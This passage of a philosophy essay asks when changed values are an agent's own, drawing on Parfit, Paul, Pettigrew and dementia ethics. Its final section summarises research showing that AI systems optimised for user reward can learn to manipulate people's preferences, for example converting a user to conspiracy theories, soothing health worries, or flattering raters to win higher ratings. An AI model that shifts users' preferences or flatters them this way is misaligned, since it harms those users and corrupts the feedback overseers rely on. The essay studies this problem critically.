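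*One—But Not the Same* argues that debates about whether someone survives death or a radical change in moral values are about being numerically the same person. If so, Starmans and Bloom are probably right that most of these experiments have little bearing on those debates. But their objection is weaker against the work on the true self, because Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked whether a change came from deep within the person, not whether anyone had ceased to exist. That question is much closer to whether the person's new values are his own.

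### When an AI companion changes

The Replika app gives each user an AI companion to talk to. In 2023 its maker stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role play. De Freitas and colleagues found that after this update many users felt their companion was no longer the one they had known, and mourned it. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, groups this work with a 2026 study by Do and colleagues of disruptions on several platforms. Between them, these studies report more negative posts, talk of loss and wishes to have the old version back.

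The users' reaction resembles that of the families of people with dementia, but it doesn't show that people judge changes in AI systems by their moral direction. The companions had stopped doing something their users wanted, so the users had reason to be upset whatever they thought about the companions' characters. Whether the update was a change for the worse also depends on who is judging. A user in love with a companion might think it had become cold, while a worried parent might welcome its restraint. An update that made companions more honest but somewhat less flattering would be a more informative test.

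Ru doubts that findings about people apply directly to AI, and proposes that users judge continuity from three kinds of information: how they recognise the system, what it is usually like, and what it is to them in particular. On this theory, a companion that forgot a private joke might seem more like a stranger than one that changed its politics. It also matters whether users had a say in the change. The theory is largely untested, and it describes what users experience. A user's grief is good evidence of attachment, but it can't show whether the companion's earlier manner was any more its own than the later one, since its maker produced both.

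### What direction can and cannot decide

The idea that the true self is good explains why improvement so often feels like self-discovery. A former gang member now approves of what he does, and so do the people around him, so nobody has a reason to look for an outside cause. When someone gets worse, his friends want an explanation that doesn't blame the man they liked. The direction of a change may therefore be better evidence of whether people will look for an outside cause than of whether there was one.

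Judging ownership by the direction of the change gives some strange results. Suppose the dean who had Beth brainwashed into devotion to philosophy had used the same psychologists to make a cruel colleague kind. By this test the kindness would be the colleague's own, though he had no more say in it than Beth had. In Tobia's reversed story, we would have to say that an iron spike revealed who Phineas really was. And a man who had worked hard to share a racist gang's contempt could excuse his hatred by saying it wasn't really his.

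The test also helps little when a change is neither better nor worse. Few people would deny that Daniel's hard-won love of jazz is his own. But it is not a moral improvement, and Lee and Feldman's participants were less inclined to attribute neutral changes to the true self than changes for better or worse.

The most serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on the judge's values. The Russian's socialist wife and the neighbouring landowner will disagree about whether he was corrupted and about where his true self lies. In a village where everyone reveres the Leader, people would see a doubter's growing reverence as his better nature awakening. Each judge is reporting whether they approve of the change, which we already knew from their values. In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium*, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be readier to see the injured Gage as the same man if he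 consciously embraced his new character. If she is right, even people who seem to judge by direction alone may give some weight to endorsement.

A moral realist, who believes that there are objective truths about right and wrong, can accept all of the experimental results and still deny that the true self varies from judge to judge. The experiments show only that people's opinions about the true self follow their values. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient is recovering because one of them badly wants him to, but their disagreement doesn't change whether he is. If giving the land to the peasants really is right, the wife sees her husband's true self correctly and the landowner doesn't.

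This answer saves the theory but makes the test nearly useless in a dispute. The wife would have to establish that socialism is correct before she could say whether her husband's new values are his own, and if she could do that, she would hardly need the test. Realists also usually want to blame people for wicked values, which is harder if such values never really belong to anyone.

They also need to explain why a good value should be this particular person's. On their view, moral truth is the same for everyone, so a true self that consists of the right values would be the same in everyone too, and it would be odd to call it Phineas's own. The best reply, which goes back at least to Plato, is that each person has a capacity to recognise what is good, and a change belongs to him when it comes from using that capacity. This is plausible, but it means that whether the change is Phineas's own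 depends on how it happened. His kindness is his own if he became kind because he came to see what his cruelty did to people, but not if he became kind because a spike went through his head, since he would then have moved in the right direction without recognising anything.

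## Reaching a decision when the tests disagree

Few changed agents pass or fail every test. The table applies five of the tests to cases from earlier sections. It leaves out the direction of the change, because people who disagree about an agent's values will usually disagree about that too. "Open" means the story leaves out something we would need to know.

| Case | Is it the same agent? | Does anything still protect what the old values protected? | Does the process make the new values the agent's own? | Did the earlier self approve? | Does the later self approve? |
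|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Russian | Yes, though less connected to his youth | Open: we don't know what he would do if the peasants went hungry | Open: Parfit says only that the ideals fade | No | Yes |
| Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz | Yes | Yes; he gave nothing up | Yes | Yes; he set out to try it | Yes |
| Elsa, who learned to love it in a cult | Yes | Open: we don't know what she gave up for the cult | No | Open: she may have joined freely without agreeing to the drugs | Yes |
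| Gandhi after 100 pills | Yes | No; he has no reluctance to kill left | Divided: he chose every pill, but the pills bypassed his judgement | Divided: each self approved of the next pill, but the first would have rejected the total | Open: he no longer minds killing, but may not be glad of that |
| A new parent | Yes | Mostly; friends still matter, though less than the child | Usually, though there is no turning back | Open: some people long for a child and others are indifferent | Usually |
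| The hospital's retrained model | Yes, if the agent is the system that answers the letters | Open until someone tests it with a difficult letter | No, if its old preference was steady enough to be a value | Open, but a saved copy could answer | Open, and its approval would be weak evidence |

Daniel passes every test. Elsa fails the process test but approves of the result. Her approval counts for little because the cult produced it. If the hospital's model expressed a preference for reassuring patients, that would count for little for the same reason.

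A parent who was indifferent to children before having one fails a different test, because her earlier self never approved of caring about a child above everything else. Yet hardly anyone would say that her love isn't her own. So a lack of earlier approval can't show by itself that a value is foreign, though it is further evidence of this when something is already wrong with the process that produced the value.

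Gandhi's row is divided even within single cells, but people who have to deal with him can act without resolving this. They should keep him away from potential victims whether or not his indifference to killing is his own. The two open cells matter more for the Russian. His wife could find out how his ideals faded and watch what he does after a bad harvest. If his neighbours flattered him out of his socialism and he now ignores hungry tenants, she has a much stronger reason to hold him to the document.

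Even a clear answer about whether later values are the agent's own may not settle what to do. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child also needs to know how much weight to give her future love for the child.

### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like until they have it and it changes some of their deepest preferences. In *Choosing the self we want to be*, Paul explains that having a first child is transformative for many people.

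Such experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which people choose the option with the highest expected utility. The theory requires a value for each outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. According to Paul, someone who has never been a parent cannot assign a value to being one, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her. Even if she could, she might value it differently afterwards, and the theory doesn't specify which value to use.

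Several philosophers think the first difficulty is exaggerated. Someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, for example, knows something about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. They argue that it would be perfectly rational to look. Paul replies that people who choose in this way are relying on other people's values rather than on a view of what their own lives would be like, which many prospective parents try to imagine.

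Sarah Moss adds a reason for caution about other people's reports. Suppose half of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only one in ten of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't yet know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. She would need to know that she isn't an exception, and with transformative experiences it may be hard to tell what would make someone an exception.

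Reports from others are probably good enough for many decisions, since people who consult them usually learn something. But the second difficulty would remain even for someone who could foresee everything. She would know how she feels now and how she will feel about her child, and would still have to decide between two sets of values.

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This lets them choose for a reason they already have. However, curiosity about oneself seems a poor reason to bring a child into the world, and it doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having children and joining a monastery.

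### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person as a group of selves and basing decisions on an average of their values. In a shorter account of the same title for Open for Debate (2021), he describes the present self as holding power on behalf of this group until the next self takes over. The present self may give its own values somewhat more weight, but it owes something to the selves who will live with its decisions.

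Suppose a teacher is considering a new career in a bank. To her present self, the new career is worth 3 and staying is worth 6. If she moves, she will come to value what banking offers, and the career will be worth 9 to the self it produces. If she stays, teaching will be worth 5 to her later self, who will have tired of it slightly. Let w be the weight she gives her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − w. Then:

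new career: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

staying: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

The new career scores higher if 9 − 6w is greater than 5 + w, which means w must be below 4/7, or about 57 percent. If she weighs the two selves equally, the new career scores 6 and staying scores 5.5, so she should move. If she gives her present self two-thirds of the weight, the scores are 5 and about 5.7, so she should stay. To use the method, she only needs to know whether w is above or below 4/7.

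Only the selves who would exist if she chose an option count towards its value, so what the banker would think of teaching is irrelevant to the value of staying. Pettigrew gives a similar example in which Aneri chooses between the police and a job in conservation. Police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 10 once she had come to value conformity more. The conservation job is worth 5 throughout, because taking it wouldn't change her. Police work therefore has the higher value if her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight.

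If Aneri became a police officer, she would value the conservation job at only 1. If we used that value for her later self's view of the job, the threshold would rise to 9/11. Pettigrew's rule seems right, because if she takes the conservation job, the police officer who would have disliked it will never exist.

Pettigrew also argues that someone may owe her past selves' values some weight if their sacrifices put her where she is. For example, a violinist whose younger self gave up every weekend to practise might have a reason to keep performing for a while, even though she no longer wants to. But he doesn't specify exactly how much weight any self should get.

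One possible rule is to give a future self less weight the more its values differ from one's present ones. An OUPblog post on major life decisions illustrates the rule's appeal with a man making an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity. He expects to move to the political right as he ages, as he has seen many others do, and he abhors the views of the man he may become. It would be strange for him to let that man decide. But if he always followed the rule, he would never make a choice he expected to change his values greatly, even when the new values were reasonable.

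The calculation also treats a later self whose values somebody imposed the same as one with values of its own. Suppose joining the cult is worth −5 to Elsa now, staying away is worth 5 to her both now and later, and the cult's drugs and techniques would make membership worth 100 to her. If her present self has nine-tenths of the weight, joining scores 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 100 = 5.5, which beats 5. Unless later selves had no weight, a cult could always make joining score higher by making its members enthusiastic enough. So we need to apply the tests of ownership before we assign the weights, and give little or no weight to values that someone would have to impose by manipulation.

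According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul instead objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem was how to see them as parts of a single life. This describes the method fairly, but someone who can't yet identify with her future self may have no better way to take that self into account.

### Whether the selves share a scale

A more serious objection is that the method requires utilities to be comparable between selves, and they may not be. As we saw, rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, so we could halve those of the self who works at the bank, turning the 9 into 4.5. The new career would then score between 3 and 4.5 and staying between 5 and 6, so staying would win whatever the weights.

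Pettigrew explains why we can't put different selves' values on a common scale by assigning 0 to the worst outcome each self can think of and 1 to the best. In his example, Michael keeps thinking up more horrible forms of torture. Each new one becomes the bottom of the scale and pushes everything else up, so the calculated value of a lemon ice cream rises even though Michael doesn't like ice cream any more than he did before.

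Another approach, suggested by the economist John Harsanyi, is to compare people's utilities by imagining ourselves in their place. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self with one outcome or her future self with another. But if becoming a police officer is a transformative experience, she can't imagine it well enough to answer. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) argue that preferences of this kind make more sense than some critics have supposed, but doubt that they are a promising basis for comparing different people's well-being.

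We might instead look for things whose value hasn't changed. If Aneri likes chocolate ice cream and lemon sorbet as much after joining the police as before, and prefers the chocolate, these could serve as fixed points on a common scale. Pettigrew objects that his method assigns utilities to complete outcomes. Each outcome includes how much freedom Aneri has as well as what she eats, and she will value that freedom differently once she joins the police. So she will value her life as a whole differently even if the dessert is the same.

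Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales of different selves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether any such proposal succeeds. People do make rough comparisons. We have little doubt, for example, that a man's grief at sixty for his wife is stronger than his disappointment at six over a cancelled picnic. Such comparisons may be enough when one option is far better than the other for some self, but not when the answer depends on whether a weight is just above or below 4/7.

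Pettigrew also notes that his method can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. He therefore requires a description that includes everything any past, present or possible future self cares about. This avoids favouring one self's concerns, but such a description is hard to give for someone whose future concerns we can't yet imagine.

### Deciding for someone with dementia

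Relatives and doctors sometimes have to choose between a person's earlier and later selves with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Suppose a judge who prizes her sharp mind signs an advance directive, a document that sets out how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. In it she refuses antibiotics once she no longer recognises her children. Ten years later she has dementia and has just caught pneumonia. She doesn't recognise her children, but she enjoys the radio and her neighbour's dog.

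Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) discusses three influential views that bear on such cases. Ronald Dworkin distinguished *experiential interests*, in having pleasant experiences, from *critical interests*, in the things that make a person's life a good one. He thought that critical interests depend partly on a person's own convictions, and that when she no longer has any view of her life as a whole, we should look back to the view she used to hold. This supports following the judge's directive.

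Rebecca Dresser thinks that patients' interests depend on what they are capable of now. Privacy and dignity matter to most people, but Dresser considers it nonsense to claim they affect the well-being of many patients with severely damaged minds. On her view, the judge has an interest in recovering and going back to the dog. Dresser also observes that people can be wrong about what life with dementia will be like, which is a good reason to distrust a directive based on such a prediction.

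Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things. They can give some reason why something is good and accept that they might be wrong, even though they have no view of their lives as a whole. As long as they can do this, she thinks we should treat their present values as we would anyone else's. Jaworska later required only the ability to care about something in a sustained way. She describes a Mr O'Connor, once a deeply religious man, who would never have agreed to forgo life-saving treatment. Alzheimer's wore away most of his faith, and after losing his wife he said he was ready to die. On Jaworska's view, we should go by what he wants now.

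Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin and Jaworska each give all the authority to one outlook, either past or present. In his example, Ms Bell used to care a great deal about keeping her family's heirlooms and now delights in giving them away to neighbours. On Jaworska's later view, her old wish is irrelevant to her interests if she still cares about making people happy at eighty-five, but it becomes relevant again if she can no longer care about anything at eighty-eight. Someone looking after her at eighty-five could foresee this and would have to wonder whether to start saving the heirlooms.

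He suggests we consider each value separately. Normally, a person's present values replace her earlier ones because she is *answerable* for the change. She can still understand what she used to care about, so it makes sense to ask why she changed her mind. If dementia has destroyed that understanding, she never revised the old value, so it remains hers. But what she cares about now counts too. If a scholar with dementia no longer understands his research and wants only to be with his family, acting in his interests could mean both getting his last book finished and making sure his family visits.

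When former and present values conflict, Franklin-Hall proposes that we imagine the person as she was just before the illness. She sees how her later self lives, sympathises with that self, and knows that she will soon be living that life. In the judge's case, we would ask whether she would still refuse the antibiotics after watching her later self with the dog. Franklin-Hall accepts that this may seem to favour the earlier self, but points out that only the healthy self could consider both points of view. His proposal is about what would be good for the patient, and he does not claim that this alone settles what doctors should do.

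Some philosophers reject this approach because they think nothing can benefit a person unless she responds to it at the time, or would if she knew about it. Franklin-Hall replies with the story of Jay, who abandoned his family and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She finally forgives him in a voicemail, but he is so ill that the call merely annoys him, and he dies before he recovers. Franklin-Hall thinks her forgiveness was still good for him. This seems right, but Jay presumably still wanted forgiveness while he was ill, and would have been moved by the call if he had felt better. The judge, by contrast, may have permanently lost her pride in her mind.

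His more convincing example is a grandmother who can no longer recognise the grandchildren she adored. Nobody would say she has changed her mind about how much they matter.

The idea of answerability also applies beyond dementia. Franklin-Hall says that a person who lets his ideals fade while thinking about other things is still answerable for losing them if he could have reflected on them. So if Parfit's landowner can still explain what once drew him to socialism, his present values determine what is good for him. His wife may still feel bound by her promise, but that is a separate matter.

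Answerability is not enough when someone has manipulated the agent. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed, can probably still understand why she used to work shorter hours, but that doesn't excuse the dean. The hospital's retrained model may also be able to list the arguments for telling patients the truth, although those arguments played no part in changing its preference. Franklin-Hall leaves manipulation aside, so we would need to combine his test with a process test.

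### When the adviser can change the person

Unlike the Russian's wife, who did not set out to make her husband a conservative, an AI assistant may have helped cause the change it has to respond to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice is now truly satisfied, though the change might have horrified her earlier self.

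Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. The world is in some state, s. The system takes an action, a, and the world moves to a new state, s′, with a certain probability. A reward function gives the step a score, R(s, a, s′), and the system tries to get the highest expected total. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. The probability of each result then has the form

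T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so the system's action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and two of them may score the same step differently. If no way of behaving is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have, they call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The ordinary Bob never wants to see them, but if he does see them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. The ordinary Bob scores the first exposure −100, and the converted Bob scores each later one +100. The total after three exposures is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

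Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system gains by converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more reason to influence the person |
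| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | It can lock in old preferences, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have become without the system | The system can't help the person do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
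| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, looking only one step ahead | Some bad influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of whichever self the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which self is correct, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

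The failure of initial reward is the most surprising, because a system can have reason to change someone's preferences even when it optimizes only for the original ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. By his initial preferences, his assistant should encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences each further step scores −10, but the assistant keeps him at it. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers.

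ParetoUD is their own proposal, with "UD" standing for "unambiguous desirability". The system may act only in ways that every possible self considers at least as good as its doing nothing. From these actions, it chooses one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This permits influence that all the selves welcome, but the ordinary Bob objects to any exposure, so the system has to leave him alone.

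Some researchers have hoped to prevent unwanted influence by changing how far ahead a system plans. A system that plans only a little way ahead has less chance to reshape anyone and less to gain from it. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average real-time reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. But a system that plans only a little way ahead has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets an immediate response and erodes users' trust later.

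They argue that existing training methods already resemble some of these objectives. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is close to final reward, because people rate each answer after it has already influenced them. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering its raters or sounding more authoritative than it should.

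The examples are simple, and show that each objective can fail but not how often. The model also assumes that we know every reward function the person might have and how her preferences would develop without the system. In practice, designers would have to estimate both. Even knowing all of this wouldn't settle which objective is right. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano scales, which Bob hates at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would now want the system to persist.

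Kanwal and Tran's 2026 scheme requires that people endorse the result, which resembles final reward, and limits how far preferences may move from a baseline, which resembles a looser version of the constrained objective. Using both conditions avoids some of the failures in the table.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between systems that rarely do anything a possible self would object to and systems that rely on difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. For Alice's assistant, the judgement would depend on why she changed her mind. If she changed it after talking to her doctor, the assistant should probably order the food. But if the change came after months of the assistant's own reassurance, it should first tell her what it has been doing and remind her of the worries it soothed.
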